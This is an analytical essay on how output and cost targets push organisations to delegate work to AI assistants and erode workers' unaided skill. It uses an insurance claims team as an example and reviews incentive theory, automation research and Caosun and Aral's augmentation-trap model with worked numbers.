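# How output and cost targets lead organisations to hand work to AI and lose human skill without meaning to

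## Output targets, delegation and human skill

Deskilling is the loss of skill in a workforce as machines or fixed procedures take over parts of its work. Worry about it dates from the late nineteenth century, when factory machinery eliminated whole roles and usually lowered the pay of the people who had filled them, according to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM. AI systems that read files, draft letters, write code and recommend decisions have raised the same worry in offices. How far it is justified depends partly on what the systems can do and partly on how employers measure work. An organisation that tracks how much its staff finish and what each item costs gives them a good reason to hand the work to AI, and it may have no measure that would show if they forgot how to do the work themselves.

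Suppose an ordinary team of ten people settles household claims at an insurance company. For each claim, a handler reads the file, checks the policy wording, works out the likely cause of the damage, decides what to pay and writes to the customer. Last year the company gave the team an AI assistant that reads the file and drafts the decision and the letter. Handlers now read the draft, correct any faults they notice, and send it. Each week the team leader sees the number of claims settled, the staff time per claim, and the share of claims on which handlers used the assistant. All three figures have improved since the assistant arrived, but none of them measures whether a handler could still settle a subsidence claim alone, or would notice if the draft had the cause of the damage wrong.

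### Terms

A *throughput metric* measures how much work people finish in a period, such as claims settled per week. A *cost metric* measures the resources the work uses, such as staff time or spending per claim. A *usage metric* measures how much AI a person or team uses, regardless of the result. Some companies turn it into an internal leaderboard.

*Delegation* means letting an AI system do all or part of a cognitive task that a person did before. The claims handlers have delegated the reading, deciding and drafting, and kept the checking. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes delegation from capability, which is what a person can do, and from reliance, which is the pattern of dependence on AI that a person falls into. A company rule about when to use the assistant influences delegation but does not set capability or reliance, which shift as people work under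 the rule.

*Unaided skill* is how well a person does the task, or judges an output, without AI help. It has several parts. *Adaptive Complementarity* lists execution, oversight, exploration and framing as components of capability that can change separately. A handler might get worse at drafting settlements but stay good at spotting doubtful invoices, or the reverse.

*Skill erosion* is the loss of unaided skill that a person once had. *Missed skill formation* is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because AI does the work that used to teach it. Erosion can in principle be detected by testing the same person before and after they start using AI. A newcomer never had the skill, so they can only be compared with earlier newcomers at the same stage. Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara told Communications of the ACM that AI speeds up experienced engineers but harms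 younger workers, who learn by working alongside experts.

Loss of skill also differs from loss of effort. If the company rewards checking, a handler who can still catch a wrong draft but no longer bothers to look may start looking again, but one who can no longer tell a wrong draft from a right one will not improve, at least until she has relearned the job.

### From the measure to the lost skill

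Four links connect the team leader's screen to a decline in what the handlers can do.

1. A measure rewards delegation.
2. Delegation reduces practice.
3. With less practice, unaided skill falls.
4. The measure does not show the fall.

Any of these links can fail in a particular workplace. A target may offer little reward if nobody's pay or standing depends on it. Claims handlers may get better practice than before if they use the time they save to work the hardest claims by hand. Some skills may survive long disuse. If a bad decision leads to a complaint or a reopened file within days, a throughput metric that subtracts reopened files will capture at least part of the damage. Each link needs to be tested separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

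Workers also have a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on targets. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a worker spends effort to do a task by hand and avoids that effort by delegating it to AI. The organisation gains from delegation only when the AI's expected value on the task is above zero, but the worker delegates whenever that value plus the effort saved is above zero. The worker therefore delegates some tasks on which the organisation can expect a loss, because the effort saved outweighs it. This is a case of *incentive misalignment*, a gap between what an employer rewards a person for and what the organisation, or the worker, needs over the long run. A throughput target widens the range of such tasks by giving the worker a further reason to delegate.

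### What an hour of practice costs on paper

An invented example shows how strongly an output target can favour using the assistant. Suppose a claim takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 minutes with the assistant, and the decisions are equally good either way. In a 40-hour week, a handler settles 40 claims by hand or 120 with the assistant. If she does one claim in ten by hand to stay in practice, her average claim takes 24 minutes (a tenth of 60 plus nine tenths of 20), and she settles 100.

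| | All by hand | All with AI | One in ten by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled per week | 40 | 120 | 100 |
| Staff minutes per claim | 60 | 20 | 24 |
| Share of claims using AI | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Hours of unaided practice | 40 | 0 | 10 |

Practice lowers her measured output by a sixth, raises her cost per claim by a fifth and reduces her AI usage, so on every figure the team leader has, she looks worse than a colleague who never practises. She does better only on the measure in the bottom row of the table, which the team leader's screen does not show.

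Practice by hand reduces output by a larger share as the assistant gets faster. If an AI-assisted claim took 10 minutes instead of 20, full delegation would yield 240 claims a week and the one-in-ten rule 160, so the rule would reduce measured output by a third. In general, if *h* is the time by hand, *a* the time with AI and *s* the share done by hand, practice reduces output by a fraction *s*(*h* − *a*) / (*a* + *s*(*h* − *a*)), which grows as *a* shrinks. At the original speeds, doing only one claim in fifty by hand reduces output by just under 4 percent.

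This arithmetic does not prove that the practice is worth having. If the assistant never fails and its drafts never need a competent reader, losing the twenty claims is a waste. According to *Adaptive Complementarity*, keeping a capability becomes more valuable if it is expensive to reacquire, hard to substitute, or especially useful when the AI fails or circumstances change. A manager deciding whether to give up twenty claims a week knows the size of that loss but has to guess how far these conditions apply.

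### Why the unmeasured task starves

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases of organisations that rewarded one behaviour while wanting another. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, and firms hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings. One case closely resembles the invented team. An American insurer wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments. The company also tracked the share of claims it paid within two days, which writing to doctors for clarification would have lowered. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

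Kerr proposes several causes, including managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and the fact that some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. He gives examples but does not measure how common the problem is. His example of an insurer also suggests that a number on a screen changes behaviour to the extent that something people want depends on it. The difference between an outstanding and an ordinary annual review there was one percentage point of salary, and many employees did not care about it. They did care about a rule that cancelled the whole rise after three absences or latenesses in six months, so the company got attendance.

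Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that such arrangements are often sensible because organisations have to serve contradictory goals at the same time. On that view, the insurer in the invented case might reasonably reward speed and leave skill to professional pride. This argument is weaker when staff cannot maintain their skills without working more slowly.

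Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is used as a target. Charles Goodhart, a long-time adviser at the Bank of England, gives its history in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a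 good measure."

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the mechanism with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. The correlation was real, but it depended on the customs when the data was collected. Claims settled per week similarly indicated a team's skill only while handlers had to know how to settle a claim themselves. With the assistant, they could settle claims without that knowledge, so the number stopped indicating skill even if no handler tried to game it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses "Goodhart's Collapse" for a faster version, in which AI agents themselves drive a metric away from what people meant by it.

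Kerr and Goodhart describe patterns, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, derived one from assumptions. In their model, a worker puts an amount of effort *t*₁ into a task the employer cannot measure and *t*₂ into one it can. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured result. The burden on the worker, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on total effort, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will work up to some limit without any incentive, and that more effort is a burden only beyond that limit.

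If α is zero, the worker works up to that limit and, having no preference about how to split the time, is willing to split it as the employer asks. If α is above zero, the worker earns money only for hours on the measured task, though both tasks take the same effort per hour. The worker therefore moves all their time to the measured task, so *t*₁ falls to zero however small α is. Total effort also rises.

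Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to prove that a fixed wage can beat incentive pay even when a good measure of output exists. In their first case, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract has no bonus. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, so the result does not depend on the usual reason for weakening incentives, which is that they expose workers to luck.

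A second proposition covers a worker who has to produce output now, which is measured, and keep up the value of an asset such as a machine, which accountants track badly. When the employer owns the asset and wants both tasks done, the best employment contract again pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom were not writing about skill, but skill, like their asset, is slow to build and hard to value. The difference is that a claims handler owns her skill and takes it with her when she leaves. In their model, a worker who owns the asset has her own reason to look after it, so the employer should offer stronger incentives for output. Whether a claims handler has the same reason to maintain her skill depends on whether her next employer can observe unaided skill and will pay for it. If that employer also hires on claims handled per week with an AI assistant, she too has less to gain from practice.

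The zero result requires the two tasks to be perfect substitutes in the worker's effort. Where they are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should instead reward the measured task more strongly. Claims work was roughly like that before the assistant. Settling a claim by hand also gave the worker an hour of practice, so a throughput target rewarded both output and practice. With the assistant, the two compete for the worker's time. This may be why a target that did no visible harm for decades can start doing harm without anyone changing it.

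Holmstrom and Milgrom say that the model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, but skill fades over longer spans. The model also carries nothing over from one period to the next, although one year's practice affects the next year's speed. It accounts well for the reward and the missing practice, but not for how quickly people forget.

### The backup that automation stops training

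*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, is the classic account of how skill depends on practice. Bainbridge observed that engineers automated what they could and left the operator with the rest, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Taking over requires skill that comes from doing the routine work, which the machine now does.

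She observed that an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few, well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Since physical skills fade without use, a once-experienced operator who has spent months monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge fades too, because recalling it depends on frequent use, and operators build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what follows. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less. Monitoring is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

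Bainbridge also saw why the problem could stay hidden for a generation. The automated plants of her day were supervised by former manual operators, and the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An employer in that position sees automation working well and has no reason to ask what skills the supervision depends on. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because they rarely require human intervention.

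Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies of operators, and applying it to claims or code is an analogy. Office work is more forgiving than flying because a handler can take an afternoon to think, but harsher because a handler who works on a file by hand gives up three AI-assisted claims to finish one, and the loss appears in that week's figures. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, published nearly thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where her ironies persisted.

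### What "without intent" can mean

Saying that an organisation lost skill without intending to leaves open what its managers knew.

Managers may not have foreseen the loss of skill. A team leader whose figures have improved for a year has no reason to suspect a problem. Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a conceptual paper without new data, uses the term "masking" for the stage before the loss, when plausible AI output leads managers to infer that they have replaced the underlying capability, and so they hire less. Rohde holds that ordinary incentives and optimism are enough to produce this, without bad faith. One firm may be unaware of the risk, but management as a whole can hardly be, since Bainbridge's warning has been in print since 1983.

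In some organisations, people notice the loss of skill but nobody is responsible for it. A senior claims handler might remark over lunch that she would no longer trust herself with a subsidence claim. Her team leader is responsible for the number of claims handled per week, the training department for courses, and the IT department for keeping the AI assistant running. They might all agree with her, but none of them has a budget, target or duty that covers the problem.

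A manager may also foresee the loss and accept it as a side effect of getting the output that the company wants now. That can be defensible if the AI is likely to be reliable by the time the skill has gone. The manager may also have a short *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead a decision-maker counts consequences. The researchers Caosun and Aral have modelled such a manager, whose choices can lead to what they call the augmentation trap, a deployment that leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. Kerr made a similar point under the heading of hypocrisy, saying that the person giving out the rewards was sometimes getting the behaviour he wanted, whatever he said in public.

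In the cases above, the loss of skill is at most a drawback that managers have decided to accept. The best-known theory of deskilling holds instead that managers take skill out of work on purpose, because doing so serves them. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers follow the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management. They separate the planning of work from its execution, gather the knowledge of how to do it for themselves, and leave workers with fragments of the job, which makes their labour cheaper and easier to control.

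The accounts are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a company that lost skill by accident may then discover that replaceable staff are convenient and do nothing to restore it. But they predict different responses to a cheap way of keeping people in practice. A manager who had overlooked the loss would adopt it, while one who wanted the control would find reasons not to. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much skilled people value their skill, but she does not say whether the managers were protecting output or authority.

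## A model of a manager who trades skill for output

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who can gain this year from a choice that lowers output five years later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model cannot describe this delayed effect because its worker starts each period afresh. In the newer model, the manager chooses how heavily a worker uses AI. Using it raises output at once but slowly lowers the worker's skill, on which output partly depends. The manager knows exactly how much skill the worker will lose and may still choose to have the worker use AI.

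Caosun and Aral assume in their equations that delegation reduces practice and that less practice lowers unaided skill. They represent pressure from targets as a short planning horizon. The model therefore shows what follows if practice and skill behave this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

Caosun and Aral posted the paper in April 2026 and have since revised it. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) replicates the April version and warns that the section numbering and some wording have changed, but mentions no change in the results. The formulas and figures below come from the April version.

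### Two equations

The worker's output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*

*S* is unaided skill, on a scale where one unit of skill produces one unit of output by hand. *u* is the intensity of AI use, from 0 for none to 1 when AI does the whole task. The first term is the output of the work that the person still does by hand, and the second is the output of the AI-assisted part. Three numbers describe the tool and the way people work with it:

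- α is what AI contributes whoever is using it.
- β is how strongly AI-assisted output depends on the user's skill.
- γ is how quickly the returns diminish as the person hands over more.

For the insurance team, α would be high if the assistant's draft were good enough for any handler to send, and β would be high if only someone who understands subsidence could turn the draft into a sound decision.

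The formula for output expands to *S* + α*u* + (β − 1)*Su* − γ*u*². When β = 1, the term that combines skill and AI use disappears, so an expert and a novice gain the same amount from the same use. The expert gains more when β is above 1, and the novice gains more when it is below 1.

The yearly change in skill is

κ*S̄*(1 − *u*) − κ*S*

*S̄* is the worker's potential, the skill they would reach and maintain with full practice. κ (kappa) is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Only unaided work counts as practice, so the learning term shrinks as *u* grows. Skill stops changing at *S* = *S̄*(1 − *u*), where the two terms are equal. A worker who hands a quarter of the work to AI therefore ends up with three quarters of their potential skill. Caosun and Aral mostly set κ at 0.3, which means that half of any gap between current skill and this final level closes in about 2.3 years. A worker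 who gives up AI recovers skill at the same speed.

The decision-maker adds up future output, discounting later years at a rate δ. Caosun and Aral set δ at 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years.

### Why an informed decision-maker still adopts

A worked example shows how the choice comes about. It uses Caosun and Aral's formulas, but the numbers are not theirs. In the example, β, γ, α and *S̄* all equal 1, κ equals 0.3, and the worker starts at full potential, producing 1 unit a year by hand. Output is then *S* + *u* − *u*².

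Slightly heavier use of AI raises today's output at a rate of 1 − 2*u*, but slows skill growth at a rate of κ, or 0.3. A unit of skill today is worth 1/(δ + κ) in total, because its effect on output fades at rate κ and the decision-maker discounts the future at rate δ. Heavier use therefore reduces the discounted value of future output at a rate of κ/(δ + κ), which at a discount rate of 0.10 is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. At the best level of use, the gain equals this loss, so 1 − 2*u* = 0.75 and *u* = 0.125.

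On adoption, output jumps by *u* − *u*², about 11 percent. Skill then begins to fall toward 0.875, and after *t* years output is

1 + *u*e^(−0.3*t*) − *u*²

The middle term is the early gain, which fades as skill falls, and the last term is permanent. Output drops below its starting level after about 6.9 years and settles 1.6 percent below it. Caosun and Aral call this outcome *steady-state loss*.

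A decision-maker who foresees both the early gain and the permanent loss still prefers to adopt AI. At a discount rate of 0.10, the early gain adds 0.31 to the value of the whole stream of output and the permanent loss reduces it by 0.16, so the stream is worth 10.16, against 10 without AI. Someone who weighted the distant future and the present equally would face a cost of 1 instead of 0.75 and would not use this AI. Caosun and Aral conclude that raising awareness of skill erosion will not prevent it, because the decision-maker in their model is already fully aware of it.

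Raising the discount rate to 0.33 lowers the cost of lost skill to 0.48 and raises AI use to 0.26. The table also includes an extreme case in which the decision-maker counts only current output, so the cost of lost skill is zero. Output and skill both start at 100.

| | Discount rate 0.10 | Discount rate 0.33 | Only current output counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use (*u*) | 0.125 | 0.262 | 0.500 |
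| Output on adoption | 110.9 | 119.3 | 125.0 |
| Output after 1 year | 107.7 | 112.5 | 112.0 |
| Output after 3 years | 103.5 | 103.8 | 95.3 |
| Output after 5 years | 101.2 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Output after 10 years | 99.1 | 94.4 | 77.5 |
| Output in the long run | 98.4 | 93.1 | 75.0 |
| Unaided skill in the long run | 87.5 | 73.8 | 50.0 |
| Years until output falls below its start | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

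Under the manager with the three-year horizon, output first rises 19 percent, against 11 percent under the patient manager, but it ends about 7 percent below where it started, against 1.6 percent. The two paths cross after roughly 3.2 years, so a review at the end of a three-year posting would still put the worker who uses AI more heavily slightly ahead. By then, that worker's unaided skill would have fallen to 84, against 93 for the worker who uses AI less.

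The right-hand column is closest to the situation of the insurance team leader, whose screen shows one week at a time. Her situation is probably less extreme, because even a manager with weekly targets usually expects to be in the job next year.

### When the loss becomes a trap

A steady-state loss can occur without anyone being wronged. A worker who chose the left-hand column for herself would be accepting slightly worse years later in exchange for good years now. The augmentation trap is a stricter test because it compares the worker's lifetime value with and without AI, discounted at her own rate. Caosun and Aral prove that workers who choose their own AI use to maximise this value never fall into the trap, since they could always choose not to use AI. The trap therefore requires a decision-maker whose interests differ from the worker's.

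Caosun and Aral prove that a firm that discounts the future more than its worker does will choose heavier AI use at every level of skill, even if they differ in nothing else. This holds as long as neither wants zero or full use. In their example, with β at 1.3 and α at 0.8, a manager with a three-year horizon picks a use of 0.26, while a worker with a ten-year horizon would pick 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86, about 14 percent lower. (The formula gives 0.74 rather than 0.75.) They write that a firm can impose its preference through direct mandates, production targets that nobody can meet without heavy delegation, and workflows that make delegating the easiest option. They add that the same conflict can arise between shareholders and managers, or within one worker who wants a promotion soon.

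The worker's loss depends on how heavily the manager discounts future output. In the worked case, a manager who expects to leave in three years has a discount rate of 0.33, just above the 0.30 at which the trap begins. That manager's choice gives the worker a lifetime value of 9.97, only slightly below the 10 she would have without AI. If the manager counts only current output, the value drops to 8.75, and she loses an eighth of everything she would have produced, in discounted terms.

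The other source of conflict is that skill may have value to the worker beyond what it adds to the firm's output. It helps her find another job, and she may want it for side projects, standing among colleagues, or her own understanding. Caosun and Aral model this value as a flow ω*S* (omega times skill) that only the worker receives. Their example is a software engineer in a city with many employers, whose ability to code lets her change jobs. An engineer in a company town has less reason to resist a workflow that erodes that ability.

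With ω in the model, the trap can appear even if the firm and the worker are equally patient. In the worked case, where both have a discount rate of 0.10, the trap appears once the value of a unit of skill to the worker outside the job exceeds one sixth of what it produces in the job. If that value exceeds one third, she would refuse AI altogether if she could choose.

Caosun and Aral's discussion of ω does not quite fit their proof. They write that cultures which prize mastery or portable expertise raise ω and so shrink the trap. But in the proof the firm ignores ω, so a higher ω does not change how much AI the worker uses and only increases what she loses. A high ω protects her if she has some say in how much AI she uses, for instance because she can credibly threaten to leave, as Caosun and Aral argue elsewhere in the paper. A handler who values her skill highly but has no influence over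 the workflow loses the most.

### Five kinds of deployment

Different values of α and β lead to five long-run outcomes, which Caosun and Aral illustrate with familiar kinds of work. They chose the examples by judgement and did not measure α or β for any of them.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No adoption | AI adds too little to be worth using | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
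| Partial use, worse off | Output rises, then settles below its start | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| Full automation, worse off | Skill falls to zero and AI alone produces less than the worker did | Customer service scripting |
| Partial use, better off | Skill falls but output stays above its start | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| Full automation, better off | Skill falls to zero and AI alone produces more than the worker did | Data entry, templated letters |

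An occupation's place in this table depends on how its workers use AI. A programmer who accepts whatever code the assistant writes gets the same result with or without expertise, so β is low. If the programmer checks and reshapes each suggestion, skill affects the final product and β is higher. Managers can choose between these arrangements, and Caosun and Aral expect impatient ones to prefer high α and low β because that combination does best in the first quarter.

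In the worked case, with β still at 1 and a discount rate of 0.10, the decision-maker adopts the tool once α passes 0.75. Adoption leads to a steady-state loss if α is between 0.75 and 1.25, while better tools leave output permanently higher. At a discount rate of 0.33, the range that ends in loss widens to between 0.48 and 1.52. The worker is in the trap only up to about 1.02, because with better tools the early gains make up for the later losses. The trap is therefore a hazard of mediocre AI, which is good enough to raise output in the short term but not good enough to replace the skill it displaces.

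"Better off" in the table refers to output, which can rise even as much skill is lost. At α = 2 and a discount rate of 0.10, AI use rises to 0.625 and output settles 23 percent above its starting level, while unaided skill falls to 37.5 percent of its potential. Caosun and Aral accept this, writing that skill loss is no immediate cause for concern if the productivity gain is large enough.

That conclusion depends on the AI always being available. Nothing in their output equation represents an outage, or an unusual case that a person must take over from the tool. Skill matters in their model for what it adds to ordinary work, whereas Bainbridge's operator needed it when the automatic system failed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes periods when the AI does not function, so the firm has a reason to pay for skill that everyday output would not justify.

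Output rises at first in all four kinds of adoption in the table, so an organisation has to test people without the tool to know whether it is heading for a loss.

### When AI replaces expertise

If β is below 1, novices gain more from AI than experts do, so they use it more. They therefore practise less, which lowers their skill and makes AI still more attractive. Experts use little AI, so they keep practising and improving, which gives them even less reason to use it. If β is above 1, the process corrects itself, because a skilled worker who relies heavily on AI loses skill, has less to gain from the tool, and returns to practice.

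When AI substitutes only mildly for skill, all workers still end up at the same skill level. When it substitutes strongly and the job offers a lot to learn, Caosun and Aral find that workers split permanently into two groups. In their example, β is 0.3, potential skill is 5, α is 2.5, γ is 1, and learning is slow enough (κ = 0.1) that expertise takes about a decade to build. Workers who start above a skill of roughly 1.67 rise to 5, and those who start below it fall to zero, although both groups have the same tool and the same potential.

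A more impatient manager, with a shorter horizon, raises that threshold, so some workers who would have reached full skill under their own plan see their skill fall to zero under the manager's. In such a job, giving juniors AI before they cross the threshold could permanently end their development while their senior colleagues benefit. On the insurance team, average output might look healthy while nobody was becoming a senior handler.

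The printed example is less persuasive than the argument, because the novice's fall to zero is not the best choice at Caosun and Aral's discount rate of 0.10. By their equations, a novice with no skill who hands everything to AI produces 1.5 a year forever, which is worth 15. If the same novice never uses AI, skill climbs slowly toward 5 and the output is worth 25. A patient decision-maker would therefore keep the novice from using AI. Refusing AI remains better than full automation until the discount rate exceeds about 0.23. The formula gives the threshold of 1.67 for somebody who puts no value on future skill. Other parameter values might produce the split under a patient decision-maker, but in this example it occurs only if the decision-maker looks at little beyond current output.

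### Predictions

Neither α nor β can be observed directly. Caosun and Aral suggest inferring them from behaviour. If experienced workers use a tool more than juniors do on the same task, the tool probably rewards expertise. They also sorted nine existing experiments on AI and productivity, using a standard rating of how much judgement each occupation requires as a stand-in for β. Among the seven with enough data, the rating separated the three in which AI helped weaker workers most from the two in which it helped stronger workers most. This supports their account of who gains at first but, as they acknowledge, does not test whether anybody's skill later fell. They found no comparable stand-in for α.

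The model does produce predictions that could fail:

- Workers who rely heavily on AI should get worse at working alone over time, and an outage might reveal it.
- Experienced staff should be the heavier users in work that calls for judgement, and beginners in routine work.
- Where AI substitutes for skill, the gap between strong and weak workers in the same occupation should widen.
- Firms with high staff turnover, short evaluation periods and little training should have a wider gap between early productivity gains and later skill.

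Caosun and Aral propose testing the last of these by randomly assigning managers short-term or multi-year bonuses. Managers with short-term bonuses should adopt more AI and their staff should lose more skill, but only in deployments close to the range that produces a loss. Where a deployment leaves workers clearly better off, the bonus period should make no difference. To test the central claim, they propose randomising how intensively a firm's workers use AI and measuring their unaided performance at the start and every six months after that.

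### What depends on which assumption

Caosun and Aral call their parameters illustrative, and the sizes and dates in the worked case are illustrative too. The figure of 6.9 years, for example, is not a forecast for an insurance office. The results are especially sensitive to κ. For the patient decision-maker, lowering κ from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles AI use to 0.25 and deepens the long-run loss to about 6 percent, though output takes nearly 14 years to fall below its starting level. Raising κ to 1, so that half of any lost skill returns within about eight months, reduces the loss to 0.2 percent.

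In an appendix, Caosun and Aral show that a loss can occur without their specific equations. They assume only that AI raises output at once, that using it lowers skill, and that skill raises output. The first small amount of AI use then lowers long-run output whenever its immediate gain is positive but smaller than the output eventually lost through reduced skill. This answers the objection that the result comes from a convenient choice of formulas, but it does not establish how often the gains from real tools fall in that range.

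The loss depends partly on the assumption that people learn and forget at the same rate. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) starts from the same assumption, then lets practice build skill at one rate and reliance on AI erode it at another. Suppose that in the worked case practice still closes the gap to full potential at 0.3, but AI use erodes skill at half that rate. Both decision-makers then use more AI, about 0.26 for the patient one and 0.34 for the manager. Neither suffers a loss, though the impatient manager still ends with less output, roughly 2 percent above the start compared with 4 percent for the patient decision-maker. With a weaker tool, at α = 0.45, the patient decision-maker again ends slightly below the start. Slower forgetting therefore reduces the range of tools that cause a loss but does not eliminate it.

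Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI never makes workers more skilled overall. They say their results apply only where AI replaces thinking, and they concede that someone who delegates routine coding might get better at designing systems or judging AI output. If those new skills last, the worker could be better off even in a deployment that counts as a loss in the model.

The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes an experiment in which school students did worse once they had to work without an unrestricted chatbot, but also a study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what AI had helped them learn. In a trial with 573 consultants, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, found that ChatGPT improved their work on unfamiliar data-science tasks,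 but found no evidence that using it made them better at answering technical questions on their own afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that people learn simply by using the tool, but it does not establish that they lose what they already knew, which is the assumption in the skill equation.

The model assumes that AI quality stays fixed, which is hard to defend over the periods involved. In the main worked case, the patient worker's output falls below its starting level only in the seventh year, when she is still using the tool she had in the first. If α rose from 1 to more than 1.25 in the meantime, her long-run loss would become a gain. Caosun and Aral agree that better AI can move an organisation into beneficial automation, but they add that β may fall while the software stays the same, because people tend to accept a familiar tool's output with less scrutiny and language models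 tend to agree with their users. A deployment that at first left workers better off could later leave them worse off. Even where better AI turns the loss of output into a gain, unaided skill falls further, because the decision-maker responds to a better tool by using it more.

Finally, the model leaves out the worker's colleagues and the wider labour market. If many firms eroded the same skill at once, it would become scarce, and employers might pay enough for it to give workers a reason to keep it. But there would also be fewer experienced people to teach it. Caosun and Aral leave open which effect would be stronger. Catrinescu has tried to extend the model beyond a single worker by putting junior and senior staff in one firm, and also lets the AI improve.

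## Models in which skill falls though nobody chooses the loss

The manager in Caosun and Aral's model knows how much skill the worker will lose and accepts it. In an older account of lost capability, managers need not foresee the loss. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why so few of these efforts lasted. They describe a pattern they call the capability trap, which talented and well-meaning managers can fall into without noticing.

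### The capability trap

In Repenning and Sterman's account, the output of a process depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. People build capability by spending time on improvement, such as training, maintenance and tracing the causes of faults, and it decays if nobody keeps it up. An extra hour of work adds only that hour's output, while an hour of improvement can, after a delay, raise the output of every later hour. The delay is a few months for something simple, like a machine's yield, and can be several years for product development.

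Suppose that senior managers set a target above current output. (One of Repenning and Sterman's own examples is the rate at which an insurer needs to process claims.) People first work longer. When they have no more hours to give, they take time from training and maintenance. Output rises at once, because capability has not yet had time to fall, and the shortcut appears to have worked. The whole loop runs like this:

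output below target → more pressure → less time for training and upkeep → more output now → lower capability later → output below target again

Repenning and Sterman simulated two responses to a shortfall. When people work harder, output rises at first but later falls. Spending more time on improvement eventually raises output but lowers it at first, so a manager who tries this approach may well abandon it before it helps.

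Repenning and Sterman explain why managers often fail to work this out and learn the opposite. In their example, managers want six more productive hours per person per week. Staff find two by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by dropping training and improvement. The managers cannot see where the hours came from, so they credit all six to the pressure they applied, three times its real effect. When capability declines months later, they have no reason to connect it with their demand for more hours, and they conclude that people are slacking again. Staff add to the confusion by hiding their shortcuts. Promotion then goes to whoever rescues the late project, and an engineer's complaint about this became the article's title.

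Settling claims by hand is the insurance team's equivalent of improvement time, and the AI assistant makes it more rewarding to drop. The comparison is imperfect because neglected machines eventually lower a factory's output, which closes the feedback loop, while a handler's loss of unaided skill may not lower output at all as long as the assistant works well. Her managers might not get even a late signal that they could misread.

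The case studies show that the pattern occurs in real companies, but not how often. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, lists learning among the things lost under pressure, and suggests that the same trap led to a fatal bridge collapse in Minnesota and problems in American health care.

### Delegation that follows recent results

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, do without managers altogether. They follow a person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks that person delegates to AI, *p*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The person delegates more when the AI's recent work has been better than their own, and less when it has been worse. With θₐ for the AI's skill, the two rates of change are:

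- for skill, θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]
- for delegation, κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The square brackets in the first line represent learning and forgetting. The person learns from tasks done by hand, faster when there is more left to learn, and forgets by delegating tasks, with Δ as the strength of forgetting. The brackets in the second line compare how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect work, and κ is how fast habits respond. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

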